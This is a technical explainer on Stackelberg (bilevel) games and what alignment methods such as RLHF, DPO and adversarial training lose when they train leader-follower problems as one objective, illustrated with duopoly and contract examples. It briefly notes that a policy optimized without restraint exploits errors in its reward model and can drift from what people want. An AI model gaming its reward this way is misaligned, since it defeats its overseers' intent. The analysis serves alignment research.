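# What alignment methods lose when a leader-follower game is trained as a single objective

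## What a leader-follower problem is and how it gets collapsed into one objective

In a leader-follower problem, two parties choose in order. The leader commits to a choice, and the follower sees it and then does whatever best serves its own objective, so the leader has to anticipate that response. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described this situation in 1934 for firms competing in one market, and game theorists call it a Stackelberg game. A road authority that sets tolls is a leader, because drivers pick their routes after they learn what the tolls are.

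Several methods of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, share this structure. A developer trains one model while a second model adapts to it. The pair may be a language model and a learned model that scores its answers, a classifier and an attacker, or a model that checks arguments and a model that writes them. Solving such a problem in full means working out how the follower would react to every choice the leader might make, which takes a lot of computation. Developers often train on a single objective instead, which removes the nested problem. This replacement is sometimes exact, but sometimes it gives a result far from the original problem's solution.

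### Definitions

Write x for the leader's choice and y for the follower's. The follower has a cost g(x, y), and for a given x it picks the y that makes this cost smallest. That y is its best response, y*(x). The leader has a cost of its own, f, and its problem is:

minimize f(x, y*(x)) over x, where y*(x) minimizes g(x, y) over y.

Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem because one of its constraints requires y to solve its own optimization problem. The solution, x together with the response y*(x), is a Stackelberg equilibrium. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) credits Bracken and McGill with this formulation in 1973. The paper also notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every instance efficiently, and that it can stay very difficult even when all the functions are convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima).

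If several responses are equally good for the follower, the definition needs a tie-breaking rule. The optimistic version assumes the follower chooses the one that is best for the leader, and the pessimistic version assumes it chooses the worst. The choice of rule matters for neural networks because they can often fit the same data equally well in many ways.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by deviating alone. MIT's *The Basics of Game Theory* (2004) describes it as each firm doing the best it can, given what its competitors are doing. Each player treats the other's choice as fixed, whereas a Stackelberg leader treats the follower's rule for responding as fixed and can choose its own action with that response in mind.

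Games also differ in how far the players' interests conflict. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two language models answer the same prompt, and each one's score is the probability that people prefer its answer. The two probabilities add up to one, so subtracting a half from each makes the game zero-sum. In a general-sum game, the players' objectives need not be opposed. For example, a reward model, which scores answers, is trained to predict human judgments accurately, while the language model it scores is trained to score high. These goals can agree on some prompts and conflict on others.

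### Two firms in one market

In the standard textbook case, two firms sell the same product and have no costs. Firm 1, the leader, puts q1 units on the market. Firm 2, the follower, sees this and adds q2 units, and the price is 12 − q1 − q2. Firm 2 earns q2(12 − q1 − q2). Setting the derivative with respect to q2 to zero gives 12 − q1 − 2q2 = 0, so firm 2's best response is q2 = 6 − q1/2, which falls by half a unit for every extra unit the leader sells.

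The leader can substitute this rule into its own profit, which becomes q1(12 − q1 − 6 + q1/2), or 6q1 − q1²/2. Profit is highest at q1 = 6. The follower then produces 3, the price is 3, the leader earns 18, and the follower earns 9.

This result depends on commitment. With the follower's output at 3, the leader would earn more in the short run by cutting its own output from 6 to 4.5. It stays at 6 only because the follower would respond to the cut by raising output to make up part of the difference. That reaction enters the leader's gradient as the response term, the part that passes through the change in the follower's best response.

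If both firms instead choose at the same time, each takes the other's output as given. Their reaction rules meet where each firm produces 4, which is a Nash equilibrium. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16. Montagnana, in *Oligopoly Notes*, derives both outcomes for any straight demand line and shows that the leader cannot do worse than under simultaneous play, because it could always produce the Nash quantity and the follower's best response would be to do the same.

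Suppose instead that firm 1 moves first but treats the follower's output as fixed at 3, the last value it observed. It maximizes q1(9 − q1), so it chooses 4.5 and expects a profit of 20.25. But the follower responds to 4.5 by producing 3.75, which lowers the price to 3.75 and the leader's profit to 16.875. Repeating the process lowers its profit further. If the leader next treats the follower's output as fixed at 3.75, it chooses 4.125 and earns about 16.24. Further rounds bring both firms' outputs to 4 and the leader's profit to 16, so in this example, updating against the latest response leads to the Nash equilibrium rather than the Stackelberg one.

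A leader can also go wrong by assuming that the follower shares its goal. The two firms' joint profit is highest when they sell 6 units in total, at a price of 6. If they split production evenly, each makes 3 units and earns 18. But if the leader produces 3, the follower's best response is 4.5. The price then drops to 4.5, the follower earns 20.25, and the leader earns 13.5, its worst result so far. MIT's notes show the same mistake in a T-shirt market where every quantity is 7.5 times as large. A firm that produces half of the joint optimum earns 1,012.5 if its rival does the same, but 759.4 if the rival chooses its best response.

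### Five collapses

A developer collapses a bilevel problem into one level by training a single objective, with no nested optimization, in its place. This objective is called a single-level surrogate. The earlier example of the firms included three such collapses: the frozen follower, simultaneous play and the shared objective.

Another way is to replace the follower's variable with a formula for its best response. The leader reached 6 above by replacing q2 with 6 − q1/2, which left only one variable and one objective. This loses nothing as long as the formula describes what the follower will actually do.

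The last collapse replaces the follower's optimization with a penalty or a stationarity condition. Under a penalty, the leader chooses both quantities but is penalized for any assumed q2 that would earn the follower less than its best profit. In the example that shortfall is (q2 − 6 + q1/2)², so the surrogate is to maximize q1(12 − q1 − q2) − λ(q2 − 6 + q1/2)², where λ is the weight of the penalty. With λ = 10 the solution is q1 = 6.32 with an assumed q2 of 2.53, but the real follower produces 2.84. The leader earns more when the follower produces less, so under a finite penalty the solution assumes a q2 below what the follower would choose. The error is much larger at λ = 1, where the leader produces 7.2, assumes the follower sells nothing, and expects a profit of 34.56 but gets 17.28. At λ = 100 it produces 6.03 and gets just under 18.

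A stationarity condition instead requires the follower's derivative to be zero, here 12 − q1 − 2q2 = 0, and this equation becomes a constraint in the leader's problem. For the two firms, this again gives q1 = 6 and q2 = 3. Zhu and Boedecker state the general version, which replaces the follower's problem with its Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions (the equations and inequalities that hold at a constrained optimum). The replacement is exact if the follower's problem is convex and sufficiently regular. The resulting single-level problem can still be hard to solve. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) explains that each inequality constraining the follower adds an either-or condition, which makes the problem combinatorial.

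| Treatment of the follower | Leader produces | Follower assumed at | Follower produces | Profit expected | Profit received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full leader-follower problem | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 18 |
| Frozen follower | 4.5 | 3 | 3.75 | 20.25 | 16.875 |
| Simultaneous play | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Shared objective | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 18 | 13.5 |
| Formula for the best response | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 18 |
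| Penalty with weight 10 | 6.32 | 2.53 | 2.84 | 19.94 | 17.95 |
| Stationarity condition | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 18 |

A gap between the last two columns is a sign that the leader has misjudged the follower, but the leader can also lose out when there is no gap. Under simultaneous play, it earns exactly what it expects, which is 2 less than it could earn. A developer who checks only whether a trained system meets its forecast would miss this loss.

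### Policies, reward models and the RLHF loop

Much of the alignment work on leader-follower problems concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: training a language model that can follow users' questions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and optimizing the language model against that reward model. RLHF made ChatGPT possible and is now one of several training stages that turn a raw language model into a product.

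The policy is the model under training, treated as a distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. These are the field's usual letters, and here x and y no longer stand for the two players' choices. The reward model is a function r(x, y) that scores a response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers fit the reward model to comparisons. In their running example, from the public dataset PRISM, models were asked who the president of South Africa was. One answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer.

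To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that people prefer response y_w to response y_l at

P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes nothing, because only the differences between scores count. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) stresses that a single score per response cannot represent a cycle in which a population prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.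 Such cycles can arise even when every individual ranks the three consistently.

The policy then learns to produce responses that score high. Since the reward model is imperfect, unrestrained optimization would find and exploit its errors. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, and the policy maximizes

the average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is a reference model, usually the policy before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), so it grows as the policy drifts away from the reference. This objective has an exact solution, which Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, use as the follower's best response:

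π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Take two possible responses that the reference model produces equally often, one of which scores a point higher. With β = 1 the optimal policy gives the better one 73% of the probability, and with β = 0.25 it gives it 98%.

Many developers run these steps as a loop. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) breaks each round into three steps: train the reward model on the current preference data, update the policy against that reward model, then sample new pairs of responses from the updated policy. People or models judge the new pairs, and the next round begins. The paper lists Claude and the Llama models among the systems built this way. The loop creates the leader-follower problem because each player's training now depends on what the other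 has learned.

Several of the collapses have direct counterparts here. Standard iterative RLHF freezes the follower, according to Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*: each policy update treats the reward model as static, although its next version will learn from the responses that this policy produces. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a substitution. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives it by solving the formula for the optimal policy for r, which gives

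r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x),

and inserting the result into the Bradley-Terry objective. The unknown Z(x) cancels, because both responses answer the same prompt, and developers can train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, derive almost the same objective from the bilevel problem. They identify one difference, which is that their compared responses come from the current policy, whereas DPO learns from a fixed dataset. A method can therefore combine an exact substitution with a freeze, in this case of the data. The paper also develops the penalty route, which penalizes the surrogate when an assumed policy falls short of the best achievable reward. If the leader's objective is bounded, a large enough penalty weight keeps this shortfall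 below any chosen tolerance, and halving the tolerance doubles the weight the guarantee requires.

### Who leads and who follows

Which player leads depends on the method. In iterative RLHF, the policy leads and the reward model follows. In reward design, whoever supplies the reward leads and the policy adapts to it. Online preference optimization starts from the reward-design arrangement and replaces the policy's response with a formula. In sequential preference games, one policy commits to an answer and another tries to improve on it. In adversarial training and red-teaming, the defended model leads and the attacker searches for inputs that make it fail. In prover-verifier games, the verifier usually leads and the prover adapts, though some games reverse the order. In debate, the model that has to commit to a statement leads and its opponent responds. When developers deliberately ignore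 the follower's response, the leader is the model under training and the follower is whatever its outputs could influence, such as a reward model or a person.

Researchers do not always agree on which player leads. For RLHF, Gauthier and colleagues call the policy the natural leader because it generates the data for the next reward model, while Shen and colleagues treat the reward as the leader. Cai and colleagues class contests between attackers and defenders as simultaneous play, with no leader. Training speed partly indicates the roles, because a player that trains close to convergence between the other's updates behaves like a follower, but a developer can set those speeds. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (2022) solves the same game with each player as leader and gets two different algorithms. When the policy leads, the reward function trains almost to convergence on the current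 policy's data while the policy takes a few steps. When the reward function leads, it changes slowly and learns from the whole history of the policy's behavior.

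## When one objective can replace two without loss

When gradient descent is used to lower the leader's cost, a single-level surrogate does no harm if its gradient points in the same direction, at every step, as the leader's total gradient in the full leader-follower problem. The formula for the total gradient shows which surrogates meet this condition. Let x and y again be the choices of the leader and the follower, with costs f(x, y) and g(x, y).

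### The leader's total gradient

Suppose the follower has no constraints and its cost curves upward around its best response y*(x). The slope of its cost is zero there:

∇y g(x, y*(x)) = 0.

This equation holds for every x, so its left side stays at zero as x changes. Differentiating it with the chain rule gives

∇²yx g + ∇²yy g · dy*/dx = 0, and therefore dy*/dx = −[∇²yy g]⁻¹ ∇²yx g.

Mathematicians call this step implicit differentiation, because it yields the slope of y*(x) without a formula for y*(x) itself. The leader's cost f(x, y*(x)) changes with x directly and also through y*(x). Adding the two effects gives the total gradient:

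∇x f − (∇y f)ᵀ [∇²yy g]⁻¹ ∇²yx g.

The first part, ∇x f, is the gradient the leader would compute if the follower stood still. Everything after the minus sign is the response term, which has three factors. The cross-derivative ∇²yx g measures how much a change in x changes the slope of the follower's cost in y, which gives the follower a reason to move. The inverse curvature [∇²yy g]⁻¹ converts that change in slope into a distance. The follower moves a little if its cost curves sharply and a long way if its cost is nearly flat. The last factor, ∇y f, measures how much the follower's movement matters to the leader.

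Each firm's cost is its profit with the sign reversed. Since ∇y f = q1, ∇²yy g = 2 and ∇²yx g = 1, the response term is −q1/2. At the Stackelberg outcome, where the firms produce 6 and 3, the direct part is 3 and the response term is −3, so they sum to zero. At the Nash outcome, where both firms produce 4, a method that follows only the direct part stops because that part is zero. The response term there is −2, so the leader could still lower its cost by producing more.

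A surrogate that imposes ∇y g = 0 as a constraint keeps the response term. *Constraint qualifications and optimality conditions in bilevel optimization* (Ye, 2019) gives conditions for its solutions. For an unconstrained follower, these require a vector w with ∇y f + ∇²yy g w = 0 and ∇x f + wᵀ∇²yx g = 0. Solving the first equation for w and substituting it into the second shows that the total gradient is zero.

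### When the response term is zero

The response term is a product, so it vanishes whenever one of its factors does. The most important case is ∇y f = 0, where the follower's optimum is also a stationary point of the leader's cost with respect to y. This happens when the players share an objective (f = g) or have exactly opposed ones (f = −g), because ∇y g is zero at the best response. Economists call this the envelope theorem. Near an optimum, a small adjustment by the optimizing player has no first-order effect on the value it optimizes. The result still holds if the leader has additional costs that depend on x alone, such as a penalty on its own complexity, because these do not affect ∇y f.

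Danskin's theorem extends the result to followers with constraints and ties. Ye and Zhu (2010), in *New Necessary Optimality Conditions for Bilevel Programs*, state it for a follower that minimizes, and reversing the signs gives the version for a zero-sum game. Let V(x) be the largest value of f(x, y) over a closed and bounded set of allowed y that does not depend on x, and let f be continuously differentiable. Then the slope of V in any direction d is the largest value of ∇x f(x, y)ᵀd among the y that attain the maximum. If only one y attains it, the gradient of V is ∇x f at that y, even when y lies on the boundary of the allowed set and ∇y f is not zero.

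If several values of y are equally good for the follower, V can have a kink, and the gradient at one of them may point the leader in the wrong direction. Suppose f = xy and the follower picks y between −1 and 1 to maximize it. Then V(x) = |x|, which is lowest at x = 0, where every y is optimal. A leader that uses y = 1 at x = 0 computes a slope of 1 and moves left, which increases V. The same problem arises in adversarial training when the worst-case perturbation is not unique.

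Even in a zero-sum game, the leader must solve the follower's problem again after every step, because Danskin's theorem gives the gradient only at the current x, using the best response to that x. Take f = 2xy − y², which the leader minimizes over x and the follower maximizes over y. The best response is y = x, so the leader's objective is V(x) = x² and the leader should choose x = 0. At x = 3 the follower plays y = 3, and the partial gradient 2y is 6, which equals the slope of V. But if y stays at 3 as the leader moves, the slope stays at 6 and the leader moves past zero without stopping. At x = −3, f with y fixed at 3 is −27, while V is 9.

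The response term also vanishes when the leader's choice does not move the follower's optimum. This happens if g is the sum of a function of x and a function of y, since the cross-derivative is then zero. Similarly, in RLHF, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the optimal policy. With many variables, the term can also vanish because the follower moves only in directions that do not affect the leader.

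When goals are almost shared or almost opposed, a developer cannot judge the error from using a single objective by the similarity of the goals alone. If f = −g + δh, where h also depends on y, the response term is δ times the corresponding term for h. This is small when δ is small, unless the follower's cost is nearly flat. If δ and the curvature are both 0.01, they cancel, and the response term can be as large as the direct gradient.

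### When the first-order condition admits the wrong points

The total gradient assumes that the follower is at its best response. Setting the slope of the follower's cost to zero does not guarantee this, because the slope is also zero at local minima and maxima. James Mirrlees found the standard counterexample while studying contracts between an employer and a worker whose effort the employer cannot observe. *Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs* (Bai, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method for such contracts, which replaces the worker's choice of effort with the first-order condition for that choice.

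Mirrlees's problem has one variable for each player:

the leader minimizes (x − 2)² + (y − 1)², where y minimizes −x e^(−(y+1)²) − e^(−(y−1)²).

The follower's cost has one valley near y = −1, whose depth grows with x, and another near y = 1 with a depth of about 1. At x = 1 the valleys are equally deep, with minima at y = 0.958 and y = −0.958. The leader would like x = 2 and y = 1, but the follower chooses the valley near y = 1 only until x passes 1, then switches to the other. The leader's best outcome is therefore x = 1 and y = 0.958, at a cost of 1.00.

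Setting the follower's slope to zero gives x = e^(4y)(1 − y)/(1 + y), a smooth curve that passes through both valleys and the ridge between them. Ye and Zhu report three solutions to the resulting single-level conditions, and none of them is the true optimum.

| x | y | What y is for the follower | Leader's cost at this point | Leader's cost after the follower's best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
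| 1.99 | 0.895 | Local minimum | 0.01 | 3.92 |
| 2.19 | 0.42 | Local maximum | 0.37 | 3.97 |
| 1.98 | −0.98 | Best response | 3.92 | 3.92 |

A leader that minimizes the surrogate chooses x = 1.99. It expects an objective value near zero but gets nearly four times the value at the true optimum. The true optimum is at x = 1, where the follower's real response jumps. Minimizing the surrogate doesn't find it because the smooth curve has no jump there, so the leader's objective value on that curve keeps falling as x increases past 1.

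The error can be larger. *Necessary optimality conditions for multiobjective bilevel programs* (Ye, 2010) uses an example in which the follower minimizes y³ − 3y subject to y ≥ x − 3, and the leader minimizes (x − 0.5)² + (y − 2)² with x between 0 and 4. The true solution is x = 1 and y = 1, where the leader's objective value is 1.25. Minimizing the first-order surrogate instead gives x = 0.5 and y = 1, with an apparent objective value of 1, because y = 1 is still a local minimum for the follower. The follower's best response to x = 0.5 is y = −2.5, which raises the leader's objective value to 20.25.

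If the follower's problem is convex, every stationary point is a best response and these false solutions disappear, but gradient methods can still get stuck. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions introduced earlier add a multiplier for each of the follower's constraints, which measures how strongly that constraint affects the solution. *Transformation of Bilevel Optimization Problems into Single-Level Ones* (Dempe, 2023) reviews results that Dempe and Joydeep Dutta proved about these multipliers. The exactness noted earlier for convex, regular followers covers only global solutions. A local solution of the single-level version corresponds to a local solution of the original only if it is locally optimal for every valid set of multipliers.

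Their example shows how an algorithm can otherwise get stuck at a point that isn't optimal. The follower maximizes y subject to x + y ≤ 1 and −x + y ≤ 1, so its best response is y = 1 − |x|. The leader minimizes (x − 1)² + (y − 1)², and the only solution is x = y = 0.5, where the leader's objective is 0.5. At x = 0 both constraints bind, and their multipliers can be any nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. Suppose an algorithm reaches this point with a multiplier of 0 on the first constraint and 1 on the second. As long as the second multiplier is positive, y must equal x + 1, which the first constraint allows only for x ≤ 0. The leader's objective is then at least 1 at every nearby point, so the algorithm stops at x = 0 with twice the optimal value. To escape, it would first have to change the multipliers to 1 and 0, which doesn't lower the objective.

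One alternative avoids multipliers and works for any follower. It requires the follower's cost to be no higher than the lowest cost available to it, g(x, y) ≤ V(x), where V(x) is now the minimum of g over y. *A Sensitivity-Based Method for Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2025) describes this version as fully equivalent to the original problem for both local and global solutions. However, V often has kinks, and no y can make g(x, y) strictly less than V(x). Standard optimality conditions rely on a constraint that can be satisfied strictly, so they can fail even at the true solution, as they do in Mirrlees's problem.

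Ye and Zhu solve this by keeping the constraint on V(x) and adding the first-order condition. The extra condition is redundant, but it supplies a second multiplier, and the optimality conditions then hold at Mirrlees's solution. *Smoothing SQP methods for solving degenerate nonsmooth constrained optimization problems* (2014) tested an algorithm that uses both constraints and a smooth approximation of V. Starting from x = 0.5 and y = 0.3, the algorithm reached x = 1 and y = 0.9576 in eight iterations. The approximation is easy to compute for one variable, but it integrates over all of the follower's options, which is impractical for a neural network.

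Bai and colleagues show that the first-order condition can work for a follower with a non-convex problem if it is applied on only one side of the solution. In Mirrlees's problem, the condition describes the best response exactly for x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 0.5, so adding these two limits gives the correct solution. Their general result requires that, near the solution, the follower has a single stationary point for each x, and that this point stays close to the best response as x moves in the chosen direction. The result covers a large class of contract problems that the classical theory excluded. It is mainly useful for checking a candidate solution, because setting the limits in advance requires knowing where the response jumps.

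A small numerical error in the follower's problem can also cause a large error in the leader's. *On a Computationally Ill-Behaved Bilevel Problem* (2022) constructs a non-convex follower's problem in which an extremely small tolerance on the follower's constraints moves the computed solution arbitrarily far from the true one. The computed value of the objective the leader minimizes can also be much too low.

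### When the follower has several best responses

The optimistic and pessimistic rules for ties can lead to very different results. In Mirrlees's problem, the optimistic solution is x = 1. The pessimistic version has no solution because the value the leader is minimizing approaches 1.00 as x rises toward 1, but the unfavorable response at x = 1 raises it to 4.83. A cautious leader would stop slightly short of 1, for example at x = 0.99, where the value is 1.02.

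Ties are common when the follower has more parameters than its objective determines. Suppose the follower has two variables, y1 and y2, with y2 between −1 and 1, and minimizes (y1 − x)². It sets y1 = x, and every allowed value of y2 is equally good. The leader minimizes (x − y2)² + (y1 − 1)². Under the optimistic rule, the leader chooses x = 1, the follower sets y2 = 1, and the leader's objective is 0. Under the pessimistic rule, the leader's best choice is x = 0, which gives an objective value of 2. If the follower instead uses gradient descent from y2 = 0, y2 stays at 0, and the leader's best choice is x = 0.5, which gives 0.5. The outcome then depends on the follower's starting point, which appears in neither player's objective.

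The total gradient can't be computed here either, because the follower's curvature is zero in the direction of y2, so ∇²yy g has no inverse. *A Generic First-Order Algorithmic Framework for Bi-Level Programming Beyond Lower-Level Singleton* (2020) gives a counterexample where standard gradient methods fail because the follower's response is not unique, though it notes that such methods can still do well in applications. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) points out that if the follower's problem is convex but not strongly convex (curved upward in every direction), the leader's objective value can jump as x changes, even under the optimistic rule.

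### Retraining until nothing changes

Repeatedly updating against the follower's latest response led the two firms to the Nash outcome. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues analyzed the same loop, known as retraining, for predictive models that change the data they predict. They named this setting performative prediction. For example, a lender's risk score affects the borrower's interest rate and therefore the chance of default.

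They distinguished two kinds of solution. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that its own use produces. The direct part of the gradient is zero at a stable point, whereas the total gradient is zero at an optimal point.

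Retraining converges to a single stable point if the data react weakly enough to the model, specifically if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the maximum shift in the data per unit of change in the model, β is the maximum change in the loss gradient per unit of change in the data, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss in the model's parameters. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For the two firms, ε = 1/2, β = 1 and γ = 2, so the distance shrinks to a quarter in each round, as in the example, where the leader's output went from 4.5 to 4.125 on its way to 4.

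The stable point that retraining converges to may not be optimal, as the example of the two firms shows, but Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between stable and optimal models is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. Retraining is therefore nearly harmless when the response is weak. A stronger response can widen the gap well before it makes the loop unstable, so convergence is not evidence that the response was negligible.

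### Methods that keep the follower in the problem

Implicit-gradient methods compute the total gradient directly. They first solve the follower's problem to high accuracy, then calculate the response term. A follower with a billion parameters has a curvature matrix with 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store, so programs avoid computing its inverse. Instead, they solve the linear system ∇²yy g · v = ∇y f by repeatedly multiplying trial vectors by the matrix, then subtract vᵀ∇²yx g from the direct gradient. Shen and colleagues explain that these methods typically assume the follower's objective is strongly convex, because this makes the best response unique and differentiable. The training objectives of neural networks rarely satisfy this assumption.

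Unrolling replaces the follower's exact response with the result of K gradient steps of its training, and differentiates that result with respect to x as if the steps were layers of a network. This needs no matrix inverse, but ordinary backpropagation has to store or recompute all K intermediate states. A small K also underestimates the response.

This error is easy to compute for the two firms. If the follower takes steps of size 0.1, the estimated slope of its response after K steps is −½(1 − 0.8^K), while the true slope is −½. The table shows where the leader ends up if it uses this estimate while the follower starts each round from its current best response.

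| Steps unrolled | Estimated slope of the response | Leader produces | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 16.00 |
| 1 | −0.10 | 4.29 | 16.53 |
| 5 | −0.34 | 5.16 | 17.64 |
| 10 | −0.45 | 5.69 | 17.95 |
| 20 | −0.49 | 5.97 | 18.00 |

With no unrolled steps, the method gives the Nash outcome, and more steps bring it closer to the Stackelberg outcome. How many steps it needs depends on how quickly the follower learns. A follower whose objective is nearly flat learns slowly but eventually moves far, so unrolling only a few steps is least accurate when the follower's response matters most.

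Two-timescale methods update both players continuously but let the follower learn much faster, so that it stays close to its best response. This saves computation because neither player has to finish training between updates. However, the leader must still include the response term in its gradient to anticipate how the follower will respond. If it uses only the direct part, the leading firm still ends at 4, even though the follower responds perfectly throughout. Zero-sum games avoid this loss because their response term is zero. *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Kudo, Tanabe and colleagues, 2026) finds that two-timescale updates with the direct gradient can miss the leader's best policy, particularly when the two players' objectives conflict.

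The penalty surrogate introduced earlier has the general form f(x, y) + λ(g(x, y) − V(x)), where y is the assumed response and V(x) is again the follower's lowest cost. Its gradient contains no second derivatives, because the envelope theorem gives the gradient of V as ∇x g at the best response. The gradient of the penalty with respect to x is therefore

λ[∇x g(x, y) − ∇x g(x, y*(x))].

For a large λ, this difference reproduces the response term. At an output of 6 and λ = 10, the assumed follower produces 2.7 instead of 3. Since ∇x g equals the follower's output in this example, the penalty gradient is 10(2.7 − 3) = −3, the same value that implicit differentiation gave. A finite λ leaves a small error because the direct gradient uses the assumed output of 2.7 instead of 3.

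### Followers that learn by reinforcement

When the follower is a reinforcement learner, its expected total reward is generally not a concave function of its policy. Shen and colleagues developed their penalty method for this case. Their value penalty is the one described earlier, on the assumed policy's shortfall in total reward. Their Bellman penalty instead scores each action by the reward that would follow if the follower acted optimally afterwards, and measures the assumed policy's shortfall in those scores.

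The earlier guarantee for the value penalty applies to global solutions. For a tolerance δ, it requires a weight λ of at least C/δ, where C is twice the largest absolute value of the leader's objective. A similar guarantee holds for local solutions if the follower's policy is a table with one probability for each action in each state, every state can be a starting point, and the leader's objective changes at a limited rate as the policy changes. The local guarantee is the one relevant to gradient training, but it does not cover neural networks, whose parameters determine those probabilities only indirectly.

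The Bellman penalty needs a smaller weight than the value penalty, but it requires regularization of strength τ > 0. The regularization term, such as an entropy bonus, rewards the follower for spreading its choices and makes its optimal policy unique. The required weight grows with 1/√(τδ), where δ is the tolerance, so a tolerance a hundred times stricter multiplies the weight by ten, compared with a hundred for the value penalty.

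Both penalties require a lot of computation. To estimate the penalty's gradient, the algorithm must approximately solve the follower's whole reinforcement learning problem at every update of the leader. A larger λ makes the surrogate more accurate, but it also takes more steps because the safe step size shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/λ. If the inner solver is policy mirror descent, a standard method for regularized problems, the number of iterations needed to reach accuracy ε grows in proportion to λ/ε, apart from logarithmic factors.

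Shen and colleagues tested the method on ten randomly generated games with 100 states and five actions for each player. With either penalty, the leader earned more than when both players followed their own gradients, and the value penalty gave the highest return. They also trained agents on three Atari games from simulated preferences, which always favored the clip with the higher game score. Their method did about as well on Seaquest, and better on BeamRider and MsPacman, than the original 2017 method for learning from human preferences, which trains the reward model and the policy as separate processes. The random games are more direct evidence that the response term matters, because the baseline there omits that term. The Atari comparison is weaker evidence about why the method helped, because it involves neural networks and only three games.

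Regularization can also make the response term easier to compute. Kudo and colleagues study a leader that can observe the trained follower's behavior but cannot change the follower's learning algorithm, such as a warehouse layout designer whose robots come with built-in software. With an entropy bonus of weight β, the follower has a unique optimal policy, which chooses action b in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, b)/β), where Q is the total reward the follower can expect after that action.

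This formula has a simple derivative. If a change by the leader raises Q for one action more than for the others, the follower takes that action more often, at a rate proportional to 1/β. The leader gains if that action is better for the leader than the follower's average action. The response term therefore multiplies how much better than average an action is for the leader by how much the leader's change raises the follower's Q for it, averages that product over the follower's actions, and divides by β. Suppose the follower is indifferent between two actions, worth 1 and 0 to the leader. Raising the follower's reward for the first by a small amount t increases the leader's expected payoff by 0.25t if β = 1 and by 2.5t if β = 0.1.

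The method doesn't require inverting the curvature matrix, and the leader can estimate the gradient from ordinary records of play. Earlier methods for the same gradient needed several trials from an identical state, which are hard to obtain when states are continuous. In experiments by Kudo and colleagues, the new estimate remained reliable under weak regularization, where an earlier method often deteriorated or got trapped in local optima. In two-player games, the new method found leader policies the baselines missed, and these policies induced favorable responses.

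The entropy bonus gives the leader a gradient to follow by making the follower randomize, so that it shifts gradually from one action to another instead of switching abruptly. The gradient is exact for a follower that randomizes in this way. If the deployed follower always takes its best action, the leader has optimized against a smoother follower than the one it will face. Lowering β makes the two followers more alike, but magnifies any error in the estimated values, because the response term divides those values by β.

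## Iterative RLHF: the reward model responds to the policy

In standard iterative RLHF, each policy update leaves out the response term, which accounts for how the policy's outputs will change the next reward model. Gauthier and colleagues derive this term and argue that omitting it can lead the policy away from what people want, even though the reward model keeps receiving fresh labels.

### The term that standard training drops

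The policy has parameters θ, and the reward model has parameters φ. The policy's objective J(θ, φ) is its average reward minus the KL penalty. The reward model's loss L(θ, φ) measures how badly its scores fit human judgments, and it depends on θ because the policy writes the responses that people judge. Gauthier and colleagues derive their results for a general smooth loss on single responses, plus a regularization term, then extend them to comparisons. In their simulations, the loss on a response is half the squared error, (r − U)²/2, where U(x, y) is the response's true utility.

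The policy is the leader, so its full problem is to maximize J(θ, φ*(θ)), where φ*(θ) is the reward model after retraining on that policy's responses. The leader's total gradient splits as before into a direct part and a response term. The direct part is the ordinary policy gradient, which PPO and similar algorithms follow. The paper calls the response term the parameter-steering gradient. The objectives of the policy and the reward model are neither identical nor opposed, so there is no structural reason for this term to vanish.

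The paper rewrites the steering term with influence functions, a tool from robust statistics. An influence function measures how far a fitted model's parameters move when one training example counts slightly more. For a response y it is

I(x, y) = −H⁻¹ ∇φ ℓ(x, y),

where ℓ is the reward model's loss on that response and H is the curvature matrix of its total loss. The policy affects the reward model's training data only by making some responses more likely and others less likely. The reward model's movement is therefore the sum of the responses' influences, each weighted by the change in that response's probability.

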